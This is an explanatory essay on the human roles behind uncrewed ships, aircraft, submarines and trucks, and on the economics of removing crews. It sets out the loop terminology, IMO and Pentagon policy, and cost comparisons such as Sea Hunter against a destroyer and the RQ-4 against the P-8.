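# Human Operators and the Economics of Uncrewed Vehicles

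## What people do in a vehicle with nobody aboard

An uncrewed vehicle is a ship, aircraft, submarine or truck that runs with nobody on board. Armed forces use them to scout and strike. Companies use them to survey the seabed and, still in small numbers, to carry cargo. Owners hope to save the cost of a crew and to send machines where they would hesitate to send people. But someone or something still has to do the crew's work, such as steering, looking out for other traffic, dealing with a failing pump and, on an armed vehicle, deciding whether to fire.

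### One patrol vessel, run four ways

A coastguard patrol vessel some forty metres long, with two diesel engines, a radar, cameras and a remotely controlled deck gun, could operate in four ways. It could sail with a crew of fifteen. An operator on shore could steer it over a satellite connection. Software could steer it while that operator supervises. Or the software could run it alone if jamming or a broken antenna cut off contact.

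| Task | Crew aboard | Steered from shore | Supervised from shore | Out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Helmsman on the bridge | Operator ashore | Software; the operator can take over | Software |
| Keeping watch | Officer and lookouts | Operators watching video and radar feeds | Software, which alerts the operator | Software |
| Repairing machinery | Engineers aboard | Engineers ashore restart or bypass what they can; the rest waits for port | Software switches to spares, engineers ashore diagnose; the rest waits for port | Software switches to spares; the rest waits for port |
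| Running the sensors | Sensor operator aboard | Sensor operator ashore | Software picks out contacts; an analyst ashore checks them | Software |
| Deciding on force | Captain | Commander ashore | Commander ashore | Nobody, if the gun locks when contact ends; otherwise software |

Operators ashore or software can take over a ship's steering without much trouble, but repairs are harder to do without a crew. An engineer at a console can restart a pump but cannot replace its seal, so a vessel with no engineers aboard has to carry backup equipment that starts automatically, or else return to port slowly with the fault unrepaired.

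The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, faced the same problem when it wrote the first worldwide rules for autonomous ships, which it adopted in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers cargo ships but not warships or government vessels on non-commercial service, so it would not apply to the patrol vessel. Under the code, remote operators should take on only tasks they can carry out safely and effectively from shore.

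Once an armed vehicle is out of contact, nobody ashore can decide whether to fire its gun. The owner must therefore choose beforehand whether the gun will lock or software will decide when to fire within limits that a commander sets before departure.

The vessel in the example is *crewed* with its fifteen people aboard and *uncrewed* without them, even if thirty people on shore work on it full time. It is *remotely operated* while a person elsewhere steers it over a *link*, meaning the radio, satellite, acoustic or cable connection between operator and vehicle. It is *autonomous* in a stated task if its own software can carry out that task without a person's input along the way. It is *optionally crewed* if the builder keeps the bunks, galley and wheel so that a crew can come back, in which case the owner keeps paying for accommodation that may stand empty.

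### Where people are, and who decides

"Uncrewed" describes where people are, while "autonomous" describes who or what makes a decision, so a vehicle can be either without the other. The patrol vessel steered from shore has nobody aboard and no autonomy in its steering. When an airliner lands itself in fog, software flies the approach while two pilots sit in their seats. Autonomous weapons can likewise defend platforms with or without people aboard. In setting out which weapons need senior review, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, distinguishes supervised autonomous weapons that defend platforms "with onboard personnel" from those that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vessels.

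IMO keeps the two questions apart as well. It describes a ship's mode of operation as "autonomous or remotely-operated, with or without persons on board". An earlier IMO scale ran them together. As gCaptain, a shipping news site, sets it out, the scale has four degrees:

1. Seafarers are aboard and have automated decision support.
2. A remote operator runs the ship with seafarers still aboard.
3. A remote operator runs the ship with nobody aboard.
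4. The ship's own systems determine its actions.

The degrees are in a neat order, but none clearly fits a ship that software navigates while a full crew lives aboard and repairs the engines.

It is usually more useful to describe autonomy by function than by ship, since a ship may hold a course by itself but need people to moor it. IMO splits navigation into planning the voyage, maintaining awareness of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. An owner may automate any one of these and leave the rest to people. For each function, the owner has to record which agent performs it (a human or software), which agent supervises, and whether that agent is aboard or ashore. Kasimatis, in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, written for the ship-certification company DNV, expects autonomy to arrive "function by function and system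 by system".

Location does matter for the person held responsible. Every ship under the IMO rules should have one human master at any given time, whatever the mode of operation. The master may work from a remote centre, but should be on board if anyone else is.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's role in a machine's decisions by reference to a loop, the cycle in which the machine senses, decides and acts. A person is *in the loop* when the machine must wait for their approval before it acts, and *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself but the person can stop it. A person who can neither approve nor stop an action once it has begun is *out of the loop*.

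People can be in, on and out of the loop on the patrol vessel in one afternoon. Suppose its owner applies the IMO rules for cargo ships to it. The navigation software plans a new route but cannot use it until the master has checked and approved it, so the master is in the loop. An hour later, the software turns the vessel without approval to avoid a fishing boat. The operator ashore can override the turn immediately, so the operator is on the loop. Then a detector picks up a fire and a fuel valve closes before anyone could object, so everyone is out of the loop for that action. Throughout the afternoon, the gun cannot fire without a commander's approval.

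Military writers use the same phrases for weapons. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, a supervised one has a human on the loop, and a fully autonomous one has a human out of the loop. The Department of Defense also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, because once an operator has activated them, they can select and engage targets with no further input. An "autonomous weapon" in an American document may therefore be one that a person can still stop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a person in the loop.

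A machine can belong to one category of autonomy by what it is able to do and to another by how its users run it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril. The drone can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator must still make the final decision.

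A lost connection can also change the category without anyone choosing it, because a supervisor whose link drops is no longer on the loop. Just Security reports that in Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the targets on their screens, but each drone had software that could correct its flight path after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact. The operators were in the loop when the targets were chosen but could be out of it for the last stretch of the flight.

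In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the idea of the loop suited simpler, linear systems and has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. That criticism is fair when a single label is applied to an entire vehicle. But when the three phrases describe one task at one moment, they still distinguish whether the machine waits and whether anyone can call it back.

### From cables and radio to missions without an operator

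The earliest uncrewed vehicles had almost no autonomy. In the 1930s British gunners used the Queen Bee, a biplane that an operator flew by radio, for target practice. It kept a cockpit so that a pilot could ferry it between airfields, which makes it an early optionally crewed aircraft. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so engineers used cables to control underwater vehicles. In 1966 the US Navy used a tethered robot called CURV to help raise a hydrogen bomb from the seabed off Spain. By the early 1990s Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters on its own, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's present definition.

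Uncrewed ships came later than uncrewed aircraft. The US military had operated aircraft remotely for more than three decades when *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found the Navy's uncrewed vessels "still in their infancy", both technically and in use. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) described several decades of naval research with limited success in turning it into acquisition programmes. Commercial shipping has been similarly cautious. The container ship *Yara Birkeland* has run under human supervision since 2022, according to Kasimatis. Change has been faster in the war in Ukraine. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator, according to a Ukrainian intelligence account cited by Just Security. Institutions are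 now catching up. Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the cargo-ship rules, voluntary since July 2026, should become binding in 2032. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The argument from crew cost to autonomy

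Behind much of this history lies an argument that few people state in one breath, though its parts turn up all over official documents:

1. People aboard raise a vehicle's cost and limit where it can go.
2. Moving them ashore keeps their wages and adds a link.
3. Links fail, and operators are scarce.
4. Software can make many of the decisions well enough.

So designers hand decisions to software.

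US Navy officials told GAO that laying mines from an uncrewed submarine reduces the risk to crewed ones. GAO also reports that robotic vessels could let naval forces take on greater operational risk. The effect on cost is harder to establish than the effect on risk, because spending on shore can offset savings on board.

Uncrewed vessels "still require some crew to operate them", GAO observed, on land or aboard another ship or submarine, and in 2022 the Navy had not yet worked out how many sailors that would take. Under the IMO's rules for civil shipping, a remote centre that runs several ships needs a separate minimum-manning document for each one and enough qualified operators to cover every watch it keeps. It also needs a reliable connection with enough bandwidth and acceptably low delay, which steering from on board does not require.

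For the third premise, the military interest is clear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the expected benefit of weapons that find and attack targets by themselves is that they can operate where communications are degraded or denied. The claim that operators are scarce is less settled and probably varies by trade. There is reason to take it seriously at sea, because IMO wants remote operators to hold qualifications no lower than the international standard for seafarers, so a remote centre will often recruit from the same pool of trained officers as the ships.

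The argument depends most on its fourth premise, and that premise depends on the words "many" and "well enough". When the US Navy cut crews on conventional ships by adding automation, a policy it called optimal manning, the automated systems failed to work as intended, maintenance costs rose sharply, and the Navy put sailors back aboard, according to GAO. That machinery was older, but Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes some of the most capable AI models, sees limits in today's frontier systems too. In a statement during a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he said they are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not rule such weapons out for good, and added that they might prove critical to national defence.

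Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that designers should automate every decision. Automation saves money mostly by replacing work that fills hours, such as steering, watching a radar screen and standing by the engines. A commander spends very little time in a year of patrols deciding whether to fire, so automating that decision saves almost nothing in wages. When a vessel loses contact with its operators, its software needs to make only the decisions that cannot wait, such as whether to turn away from a fishing boat. For the rest, a designer can have the vessel do something safe until contact returns. Under the IMO rules, a ship that loses communications in a security incident should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, and stay in it until someone regains secure control.

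A cargo ship that stops and waits when its link drops loses a few hours, but if a warship's gun locks whenever the link drops, an enemy can disarm the ship with a jammer. The pressure to let software decide when to use force comes far more from this vulnerability than from crew wages, so the decision has to be justified separately from any savings on labor.

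## What a crew costs and how it constrains design

A crew costs a vehicle's owner money in two ways. The *direct part* is spending on the crew: pay, training, pensions, insurance against injury and illness, and relief crews to take over while others rest. The *design part* is the extra money spent on the vehicle because it carries people. They need space, air, water, a way out in an emergency and wider safety margins, nearly all of which add weight. Most of the direct part appears on the payroll, but the design part is mixed into the purchase price and the fuel bill, so it is easy to forget and hard to measure.

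### Filling one post for a year

Staffing one post day and night takes just over five full-time employees. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee works about 1,700 of them, assuming eight-hour days, five days a week, less 25 days for leave, ten for public holidays and a dozen for training and sickness.

The calculation is slightly different at sea because sailors stay aboard between shifts. Three sailors, each working eight hours a day, can fill one post around the clock for as long as the ship stays out. The patrol vessel with its crew of fifteen can therefore fill five posts, or fewer if the captain and the cook stand no watches. If each sailor spends half the year ashore, on leave or on courses, the owner needs two crews to keep the vessel at sea all year, which makes thirty people, or six for every post.

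Moving a job ashore does not change the wage bill much. If someone at a console on land replaces the helmsman, staffing that console all year still takes five people. The owner starts to save on wages when one person ashore can look after several vessels, or when software does the job with nobody at the console.

Armed forces also pay for many people who support a ship but are not in its crew. *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021), a guide from the Congressional Budget Office, counts 350 people for an American Arleigh Burke-class destroyer. Including the ship's share of support units and of overheads such as recruiting and basic training raises the number to 710 and the yearly cost from $80 million to $180 million.

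Taking the 350 off the ship would not automatically save the cost of the other 360. CBO notes that the Pentagon saves on support and overheads only if it cuts those too, and that some of them, such as bases, take years to shrink. The Pentagon would also still pay for the health care of retired personnel, including earlier crews. CBO leaves that expense out of its figures for each unit because the Pentagon could not change it in the near term.

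The same guide lists 380 people for a squadron of twelve Reapers, which are armed drones, and 420 for a squadron of twelve F-16 fighters. The difference of forty suggests that most of the people in a fighter squadron work outside the cockpit. It does not measure how many people are saved by taking the crew out of the aircraft, because the two squadrons do different work.

### What people add to the machine

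A pilot needs a cockpit with windows, displays, heating and air pressure, plus oxygen at high altitude. A combat pilot also needs an ejection seat and a canopy that clears the seat's path. The human body limits how hard the aircraft can turn. A fit pilot in a pressure suit can withstand about nine times the force of gravity for a few seconds, while an air-to-air missile can turn several times as hard. Designers who leave the pilot out can drop the equipment and, in principle, the limit on turning. Few have made their aircraft turn much harder, because a structure that survives tighter turns weighs more. The uncrewed Reaper has long, thin wings that help it stay airborne for long periods, and it would not survive turns that F-16 pilots make routinely.

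The Reaper can fly for roughly a day before it runs short of fuel, because its crews on the ground change shifts during the flight. The pilot of a single-seat fighter has no relief, even if a tanker keeps the aircraft fuelled. Removing the pilots from an airliner would miss most of the design saving, because the passengers would still need pressurised air and emergency exits.

The list is longer for ships, whose crews need berths, a galley, toilets, fresh water, lifeboats, and passages wide enough to carry hoses and pumps to a fire or a flooded compartment. Warships need even more. Scott Littlefield managed the programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that built Sea Hunter, a 41-metre uncrewed vessel designed to follow submarines. In DARPA's *ACTUV Christening Embargoed Media Roundtable* (2016), he told reporters that a navy has to do a lot to protect people it sends into harm's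 way, and that leaving them out might allow a smaller and cheaper vessel. Maintenance workers can get inside Sea Hunter, but it has no quarters for a permanent crew, according to Army Recognition's *DARPA and ONR ready ACTUV unmanned vessel for open-water testing* (2016). Littlefield also said that a fully operational version would have no controls for a boarder to use. DARPA's later ship, the Defiant, also has no accommodation.

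The demands a crew places on a ship's design do not shrink in proportion to the crew. *The Lightly Manned Autonomous Combat Capability (LMACC)* (Gallup and Mun, 2020) proposed a 1,000-ton missile ship with fifteen people aboard, sleeping pods taken from first-class airline cabins, and a galley just for making coffee, heating frozen meals and cooking rice and beans. That saves a good deal of space, but fifteen people still need drinking water, sewage tanks, ventilation and lifeboats. Even a few sailors need almost all of these, so a designer probably gains more by removing the last five people than by removing five from a crew of three hundred.

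A ship with no crew to feed or relieve can stay out until it runs short of fuel or something breaks that only a person on board could fix. DARPA designed Sea Hunter for a notional 70-day mission that included some loitering. Its stated range of 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots is enough for about 35 days of continuous steaming.

Carrying people constrains the design of submarines most of all. Builders start with the pressure hull, a strong shell that keeps the air inside at surface pressure while the sea outside adds about one atmosphere for every ten metres of depth. For a given depth, the shell's weight grows roughly in proportion to the volume inside, so every cubic metre of living space makes the hull heavier. The crew also needs oxygen, equipment to remove carbon dioxide, and escape hatches. A nuclear submarine can make its own oxygen and fresh water, so food usually limits the length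 of a patrol. If there is no crew, builders can let seawater into most of the hull and seal only the parts that must stay dry. Stored energy then limits the endurance of battery-powered vehicles, including large ones such as Australia's Ghost Shark.

A truck needs much less for its driver, mainly a cab and, for long distances, a bunk behind the seats. Even the bunk adds to the cost. *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), the American Transportation Research Institute's yearly survey, found that carriers combining many customers' small shipments spent less per mile on trucks than most other large fleets. The institute attributed this to their use of cabs without bunks.

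The driver's need for rest matters more. The average truck in the survey covered 85,991 miles in 2025. At an assumed 50 miles an hour, that is about 1,720 hours on the road, a fifth of the year and close to one person's working hours. Without a driver, a truck could in principle run until it needed fuel or maintenance, provided it had enough freight to carry. In 2025, many carriers had trucks parked for lack of freight.

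### How much of the bill is crew

The crew's share of operating costs is easy to find but hard to compare across industries, because each industry calculates those costs differently. For trucks, ATRI (2026) put the average operating cost in 2025 at $2.336 a mile, including fuel and the purchase of the truck and trailer. Drivers accounted for $1.028 of that, with $0.818 in wages and $0.210 in benefits, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026).

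Airlines measure the cost of a flight by the minute, from when the aircraft starts to taxi until it parks. For U.S. passenger airlines, the average in 2024 was $100.76 a minute, according to *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025) from the trade association Airlines for America. Pilots and flight attendants accounted for $35.23 of that and fuel for $33.06.

Boston Consulting Group's *How Shipping Companies Can Maintain their Focus on Opex* puts crews at 50% to 60% of merchant ships' operating costs in the years before the pandemic. But "operating cost" has a narrow meaning in shipping. Drewry's *Ship Operating Costs Annual Review and Forecast 2025/26*, an industry survey, has headings for manning, insurance, stores and spares, lubricants, repairs, dry-docking and management, with none for fuel or the price of the ship.

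CBO's figures for a destroyer, 350 sailors and $80 million a year in direct costs, allow a rough estimate of the crew's share. If each sailor costs the Navy $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, an assumed round number, the crew accounts for $35 million, or about 44 percent. Each additional $10,000 per sailor raises that share by about four percentage points.

| Vehicle | Crew share as usually given | What the total includes | Crew share without fuel or purchase |
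|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | About 44% (estimate) | Running cost and fuel | Above 44% |
| Merchant ship | 50–60% | Running cost only | 50–60% |
| Heavy truck | 44% | Running cost, fuel and purchase | 71% |
| Airliner | 35% | Flying cost, fuel and aircraft ownership | 61% |

Crew account for a smaller share of costs on a merchant ship than on a truck or an airliner when fuel and purchase are left out for all three. The ship appears to have the most to gain from losing its crew because the usual figures leave those costs out only for ships. If fuel and purchase together cost twice as much as everything on Drewry's list, including them lowers the crew's share of a ship's costs to between 17% and 20%.

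Airlines for America's *State of US Commercial Aviation* puts labour at 34.5% of airline costs in the first half of 2025. This almost exactly matches the crew share in the table, but only by coincidence, because the figure covers whole airlines, including their ground staff.

The shares differ mainly because crew size does not grow in proportion to vehicle size. A truck needs one driver for perhaps twenty tonnes of freight. A large container ship carries thousands of times as much with about twenty people, so crew pay per tonne is very low, while the fuel and the hull cost a great deal. An airliner burns expensive fuel quickly, and some of its crew look after passengers, so software that replaced the pilots would save only part of the $35.23.

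If that explanation is right, removing crews should pay off most on small vehicles that run for long hours and whose crews mostly steer and keep watch. Long-distance trucks, small survey vessels and small cargo aircraft fit this description well, while very large ships and airliners fit it badly.

A truck's driver costs about $88,000 a year, based on 85,991 miles at $1.028 a mile. A carrier that removed the driver would have to pay for the driving software, the extra sensors and any remote staff out of that sum and whatever it gained from running the truck for longer. ATRI reports that general truckload carriers had operating margins below 1%, so one that cut its driver costs by 5% and kept its prices the same would more than double its margin.

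A destroyer has a high crew share as well, but its crew does much more than steer. CBO observes that a military unit's running costs closely follow its size, but the US Navy's littoral combat ship shows that a smaller crew does not always reduce costs proportionally. The Navy planned for a core crew of as few as 40 and left much of the maintenance to contractors. Military Times' *High operating costs cloud the future of littoral combat ships* (2021) put the ship's running cost at about $70 million a year, against $81 million for a destroyer. The Navy disputed this, saying the figure was closer to $50 million. Even by the Navy's figure, the ship cost more than 60% as much to run as a destroyer, with a crew about a ninth the size. The Navy's top officer blamed the minimal crew for driving costs up.

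### Dull, dirty and dangerous work

Some owners would remove the crew even if it saved no money, because the work involves long hours of watching, exposes people to dust or contamination, or may kill them. Military planners call such work "dull, dirty and dangerous." Examples include following a submarine for weeks and sweeping mines. The US Navy planned to test Sea Hunter with minesweeping gear.

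Mining companies have all three problems in one place. Rio Tinto runs driverless haul trucks at its iron-ore mines in the Pilbara, in north-western Australia, and supervises them from Perth, well over a thousand kilometres away. The trucks carry ore over the same private roads day and night, in heat and dust. Keeping one driver's seat filled all year would take about five people, whom the company would have to fly in and house. Few commercial jobs suit an uncrewed vehicle better. Driving on a public motorway involves similarly long hours but has almost none of the other advantages.

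### Sea Hunter and the $700,000 destroyer

The best-known figures on the cost of naval crews compare Sea Hunter, at $15,000 to $20,000 a day, with a destroyer, at $700,000 a day. The comparison goes back at least to 27 October 2015, when Littlefield gave both figures at an industry conference. *ACTUV Sea Trials Set for Early 2016* (Burgess, 2015) reported them under the programme's acronym, and Defense One's *Pentagon prepares to test its sub-hunting drone vessel* (2015) published them soon afterwards.

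Nobody had yet operated Sea Hunter, which DARPA launched the following January. When a reporter asked about costs in April 2016, Littlefield said the daily figure came from a cost model and was "in the ballpark". The comparison is therefore between a forecast for a prototype and a figure for ships already in service.

Later writers dropped the qualifications. FedScoop described the $700,000 as the sum required to "man" a destroyer, although it was the cost of running the whole ship. Naval Technology's *US Navy's Sea Hunter, an Autonomous Submarine Tracker Vessel* presented the numbers as a range of estimates and suggested that such vessels could replace larger crewed warships. Even Navy Matters' *The Sea Hunter Myth* (2019), a blog post that attacks nearly every other claim about the vessel, repeated the numbers without objection.

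The destroyer's figure is hard to reproduce. At $700,000 a day, a destroyer would cost about $255 million a year. CBO's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016) gives $60 million a year for the ship alone and $140 million with all its support, or about $164,000 and $384,000 a day. The 2021 edition's higher numbers come to about $219,000 and $493,000 a day. Littlefield may have divided a yearly cost by days at sea instead of by 365, since $140 million over 200 days is exactly $700,000 a day. That is a guess, but the method would be reasonable if Sea Hunter's figure also covered only days at sea.

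Even if both figures are right, crew costs account for little of the gap. At the assumed $100,000 a year each, 350 sailors cost about $96,000 a day, or a seventh of the $700,000. More than $580,000 of the daily difference must come from something else.

Most of the difference in running cost probably comes from size and equipment. The U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) lists Sea Hunter's full-load displacement as about 142 tonnes, and The Maritime Executive's *CBO Predicts Higher Costs Ahead for U.S. Navy's Shipbuilding Plans* gives about 9,500 for an Arleigh Burke destroyer. The destroyer is 67 times as heavy but costs only 35 to 47 times as much to run, so the difference in size is large enough to account for the whole difference in cost. Per tonne, Sea Hunter costs more to run, at $105 to $141 a day against $74 for the destroyer. This does not show that going without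 a crew is expensive, because small vessels generally cost more per tonne than large ones.

The destroyer also carries missiles, powerful radar and sonar, and on many ships of the class a pair of helicopters. Navy Matters notes that Sea Hunter has no helicopter, no defences and only a small, low-powered sonar. In an interview the day before the vessel's christening, Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said that operating a crewed helicopter for 24 hours costs $600,000. If a naval helicopter carrying only a handful of people costs nearly as much per day as a destroyer carrying 350, the number of people aboard cannot explain these figures.

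Littlefield's own argument was better than the one later made from his numbers. He argued that the Navy has too few crewed warships to be everywhere at once and that cheap vessels could take on some of their jobs, though he did not expect Sea Hunter to exceed what those warships can do. Comparing the daily costs of Sea Hunter and a destroyer makes sense if the job is to follow one submarine and the Navy would otherwise send the destroyer. But Sea Hunter must be able to do that job, and Navy Matters doubts that a small sonar can hold a contact that destroyers and their helicopters often lose. In August 2025 the U.S. Navy still described Sea Hunter and its sister vessel, Seahawk, as prototypes for research and experimentation. They serve as extra sensors for crewed ships, so for now the Navy pays for them in addition to the destroyers.

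To measure what removing a crew saves, the Navy would have to run two vessels of similar size on the same task, one crewed and one uncrewed, and count everyone ashore who supports either one. A patrol boat would be a much better match than a destroyer. According to Breaking Defense, the smallest crewed warship in the US fleet when Sea Hunter was christened was the Cyclone-class patrol boat. At 380 tons, it was still nearly three times Sea Hunter's size.

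## Whether uncrewed vehicles cost less over their lives

DARPA's forecast of $15,000 to $20,000 a day for Sea Hunter was a running cost. An owner also has to buy the vessel, and buy another when it sinks or wears out. A vehicle that is cheap to run but needs frequent replacement can end up costing more than an expensive one that serves for decades. Life-cycle cost per hour allows for this by adding a share of the purchase price to every hour of use:

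life-cycle cost per hour = A/H + r

Here A is the purchase cost, H is the number of hours the owner can expect from the vehicle, and r is the recurring cost per hour.

H is lower than the design life, T, because some vehicles crash before they wear out. Suppose they crash at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that a new vehicle is still working after t hours is then e^(−λt), and adding up those chances from zero to T gives the average:

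H = (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

A drone that costs $30 million to buy and $5,000 an hour to run has a purchase cost of $1,500 per flight hour if it lasts its full design life of 20,000 hours. At two losses per 100,000 hours, a third of the fleet crashes before then. Many of those drones fly for years first, so the average life falls only to about 16,500 hours, and the purchase cost rises to about $1,820 per hour. Halving the design life as well would raise it much more, to about $3,310.

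### The RQ-4 and the P-8

In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared three uncrewed surveillance aircraft with six crewed ones. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Drones Have Flown Twice the Flying Hours of Manned Aircraft* lists the three as the Predator, the Reaper and the RQ-4 Global Hawk. The uncrewed aircraft flew about twice as many hours a year as the crewed ones because each flight lasted longer. They cost less to buy and less per hour to run, but the armed forces lost them at a considerably higher rate.

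These averages cover very different machines. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft*, a post on a defence-procurement blog, gives recurring costs of roughly $5,000 an hour or less for the Predator, the Reaper and the RC-26, a small crewed turboprop. It gives $100,000 an hour for the crewed E-8, a converted airliner with a large radar. Size probably explains more of that range than the presence of a crew, as with Sea Hunter and the destroyer.

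The Congressional Budget Office therefore also compared one pair of aircraft in detail, the RQ-4 and the P-8. The RQ-4 is an Air Force jet drone that conducts surveillance from up to 60,000 feet. The P-8 is a crewed Navy patrol aircraft based on the Boeing 737.

| | RQ-4 (uncrewed) | P-8 (crewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | $239 million | $307 million |
| Flying hours a year | 945 | 589 |
| Expected lifetime hours (implied) | About 14,500 | About 24,800 |
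| Purchase cost per hour | $16,500 | $12,400 |
| Recurring cost per hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Life-cycle cost per hour | $35,200 | $42,300 |

Dividing an aircraft's purchase cost by the difference between its life-cycle cost and its recurring cost gives its lifetime. At the yearly rates in the table, that is about 15 years for the RQ-4 and 42 years for the P-8.

The RQ-4's recurring cost is 38% lower than the P-8's, but its life-cycle cost is only 17% lower. The percentage shrinks partly because life-cycle cost also includes the purchase cost. If that were $12,400 an hour for both aircraft, the RQ-4 would still cost $11,200 less an hour, but this would be 26% of the larger total. The rest of the drop comes from the RQ-4's shorter life. The aircraft is cheaper to buy, but the Air Force spreads the price over about 10,000 fewer hours, so its purchase cost per hour is $4,100 higher.

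Crashes partly explain the RQ-4's shorter life. Between 1994 and 2019 the fleet lost 23 aircraft per million flying hours, while the Navy had lost no P-8s. If the RQ-4's loss rate stayed the same throughout its life, an expected life of 14,500 hours would imply a design life of about 17,600. Without any crashes, its life-cycle cost would be about $32,300 an hour, 24% below the P-8's, though its shorter design life would still limit the saving.

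Keating, Kerman and Arthur set out the method in *A Note on Estimating the Relative Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022), published in an economics journal. They warn that the hourly costs usually quoted cover only variable operating costs, which may make drones, with their shorter lives and more frequent accidents, look cheaper than they are. Their example uses the same two aircraft and produces the same 38% and 17% figures, so it explains the earlier result but does not confirm it independently.

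Multiplying each aircraft's recurring cost per flight hour by its yearly flight hours gives $17.7 million a year for the uncrewed RQ-4 and $17.6 million for the crewed P-8. The RQ-4's recurring cost per hour was lower only because it flew 60% more hours a year.

Aircraft can fly long hours more easily without a crew on board, but their yearly hours also depend on how much work commanders want done. Most crewed surveillance aircraft flew 400 to 800 hours a year, according to *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS. But for a few years the crewed MC-12 flew more than 1,500 hours a year, slightly more than the Reaper did in any year. The P-8's 589 hours a year was a projection, and the fleet has since flown more. If the P-8 flew 800 hours a year and half of its recurring cost did not change with hours flown, the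 RQ-4's life-cycle cost advantage would drop to about 8%.

Other adjustments favour the drone. The formula leaves out interest, which makes the P-8 look cheaper because its purchase price is spread over 42 years. Charging 3% a year on the money tied up would widen the RQ-4's advantage to about 24%. Acquisition Talk adds that the P-8's running costs come from early in its service and may understate later costs. On these figures the RQ-4 was cheaper per flying hour, but the gap could plausibly be under a tenth or nearly a quarter.

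The two aircraft also do different work. The P-8 can carry more equipment than the RQ-4, whose payload is 3,000 pounds. Acquisition Talk suggests that a better comparison would have been between the crewed E-11A and the EQ-4B, a version of the Global Hawk, because both relayed battlefield communications.

### How long the drones lasted

An RQ-4 has to fly about 10,100 hours before its life-cycle cost per hour falls to the P-8's $42,300. At the average of 945 hours a year, that takes just under eleven years, and many of the drones barely served that long. The Air Force bought 45 and has nine left, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Global Hawk*. The most numerous version, the Block 30, became operational in August 2011 and retired in 2022. A drone that flew at the average rate for eleven years would have flown about 10,400 hours and cost about as much per hour as the P-8.

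That is a rough estimate, because individual aircraft entered service at different times, and the Air Force later converted Block 30s to collect data from hypersonic weapons tests. The remaining version, the Block 40, may serve longer. It became operational in 2016, and Congress has put off its retirement from 2027 to at least 2030. The P-8's 42-year life is still a forecast. An aircraft's life depends on its airframe and on its owner's plans, which can change.

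The Air Force changed its plans for the Block 30 more than once. It had intended the drone to replace the U-2, a crewed spy plane that first flew in the 1950s, but in 2012 the Pentagon decided to keep the U-2. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, said the Block 30 had "priced itself out of" its mission, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time.

The budget proposal for fiscal 2015 reversed the decision, keeping the Global Hawk and retiring the U-2. Retiring the U-2 would save $2.2 billion over five years, while bringing the Global Hawk up to the U-2's standard would cost $1.77 billion. The Air Force's top planner told reporters that it was "a close call" and that a difference of $8,000 an hour in operating costs had settled it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Yet the Global Hawk Block 30 left service first, despite its lower hourly operating cost. The Air Force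 did not propose retiring the last 23 U-2s until its plan for fiscal 2027, according to the magazine's *U-2 Fleet, Half of A-10s Would Retire*.

Accident rates for drones have fallen over time, but at least 45 Reapers have been lost in the Middle East since 2017, according to The Washington Times (2026), and 135 remain in the Air Force. The manufacturer stopped making that model in 2025 and offers a successor for roughly $30 million.

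That is the price of the drone in the worked example. If war raised its loss rate tenfold, to 20 per 100,000 hours, its expected life would fall to about 4,900 hours and its purchase cost per hour would rise to about $6,110, more than its hourly running cost. An owner may deliberately accept such losses, but a peacetime life-cycle cost does not include them.

### The people behind one continuous patrol

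Two crews fly a Reaper from the ground. A launch crew near the runway starts it, takes off using a direct radio link, and hands control by satellite to a second crew, usually in the United States. That crew consists of a pilot, a sensor operator who aims the cameras, and an intelligence coordinator who talks to the troops below. Analysts elsewhere watch the video. One operations centre decides where the aircraft goes, and another checks the weather and finds relief crews. At the end of the flight, the launch crew takes back control and lands the aircraft. Clausen describes this sequence for the Air Force in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*.

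Keeping one Reaper over an area day and night takes four aircraft. By CSIS's count, it also takes about 49 people in mission control and 59 at the launch site, or 108 before analysts are included. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives a total of about 170. In the same magazine's *The Reaper Harvest*, General Philip Breedlove put the number at 180 to 200 people and called "manning our unmanned platforms" the service's biggest staffing problem.

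The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists a total of 212 posts by job. The largest group is 55 maintenance workers. Another 30 people work on the video and 12 on intercepted signals.

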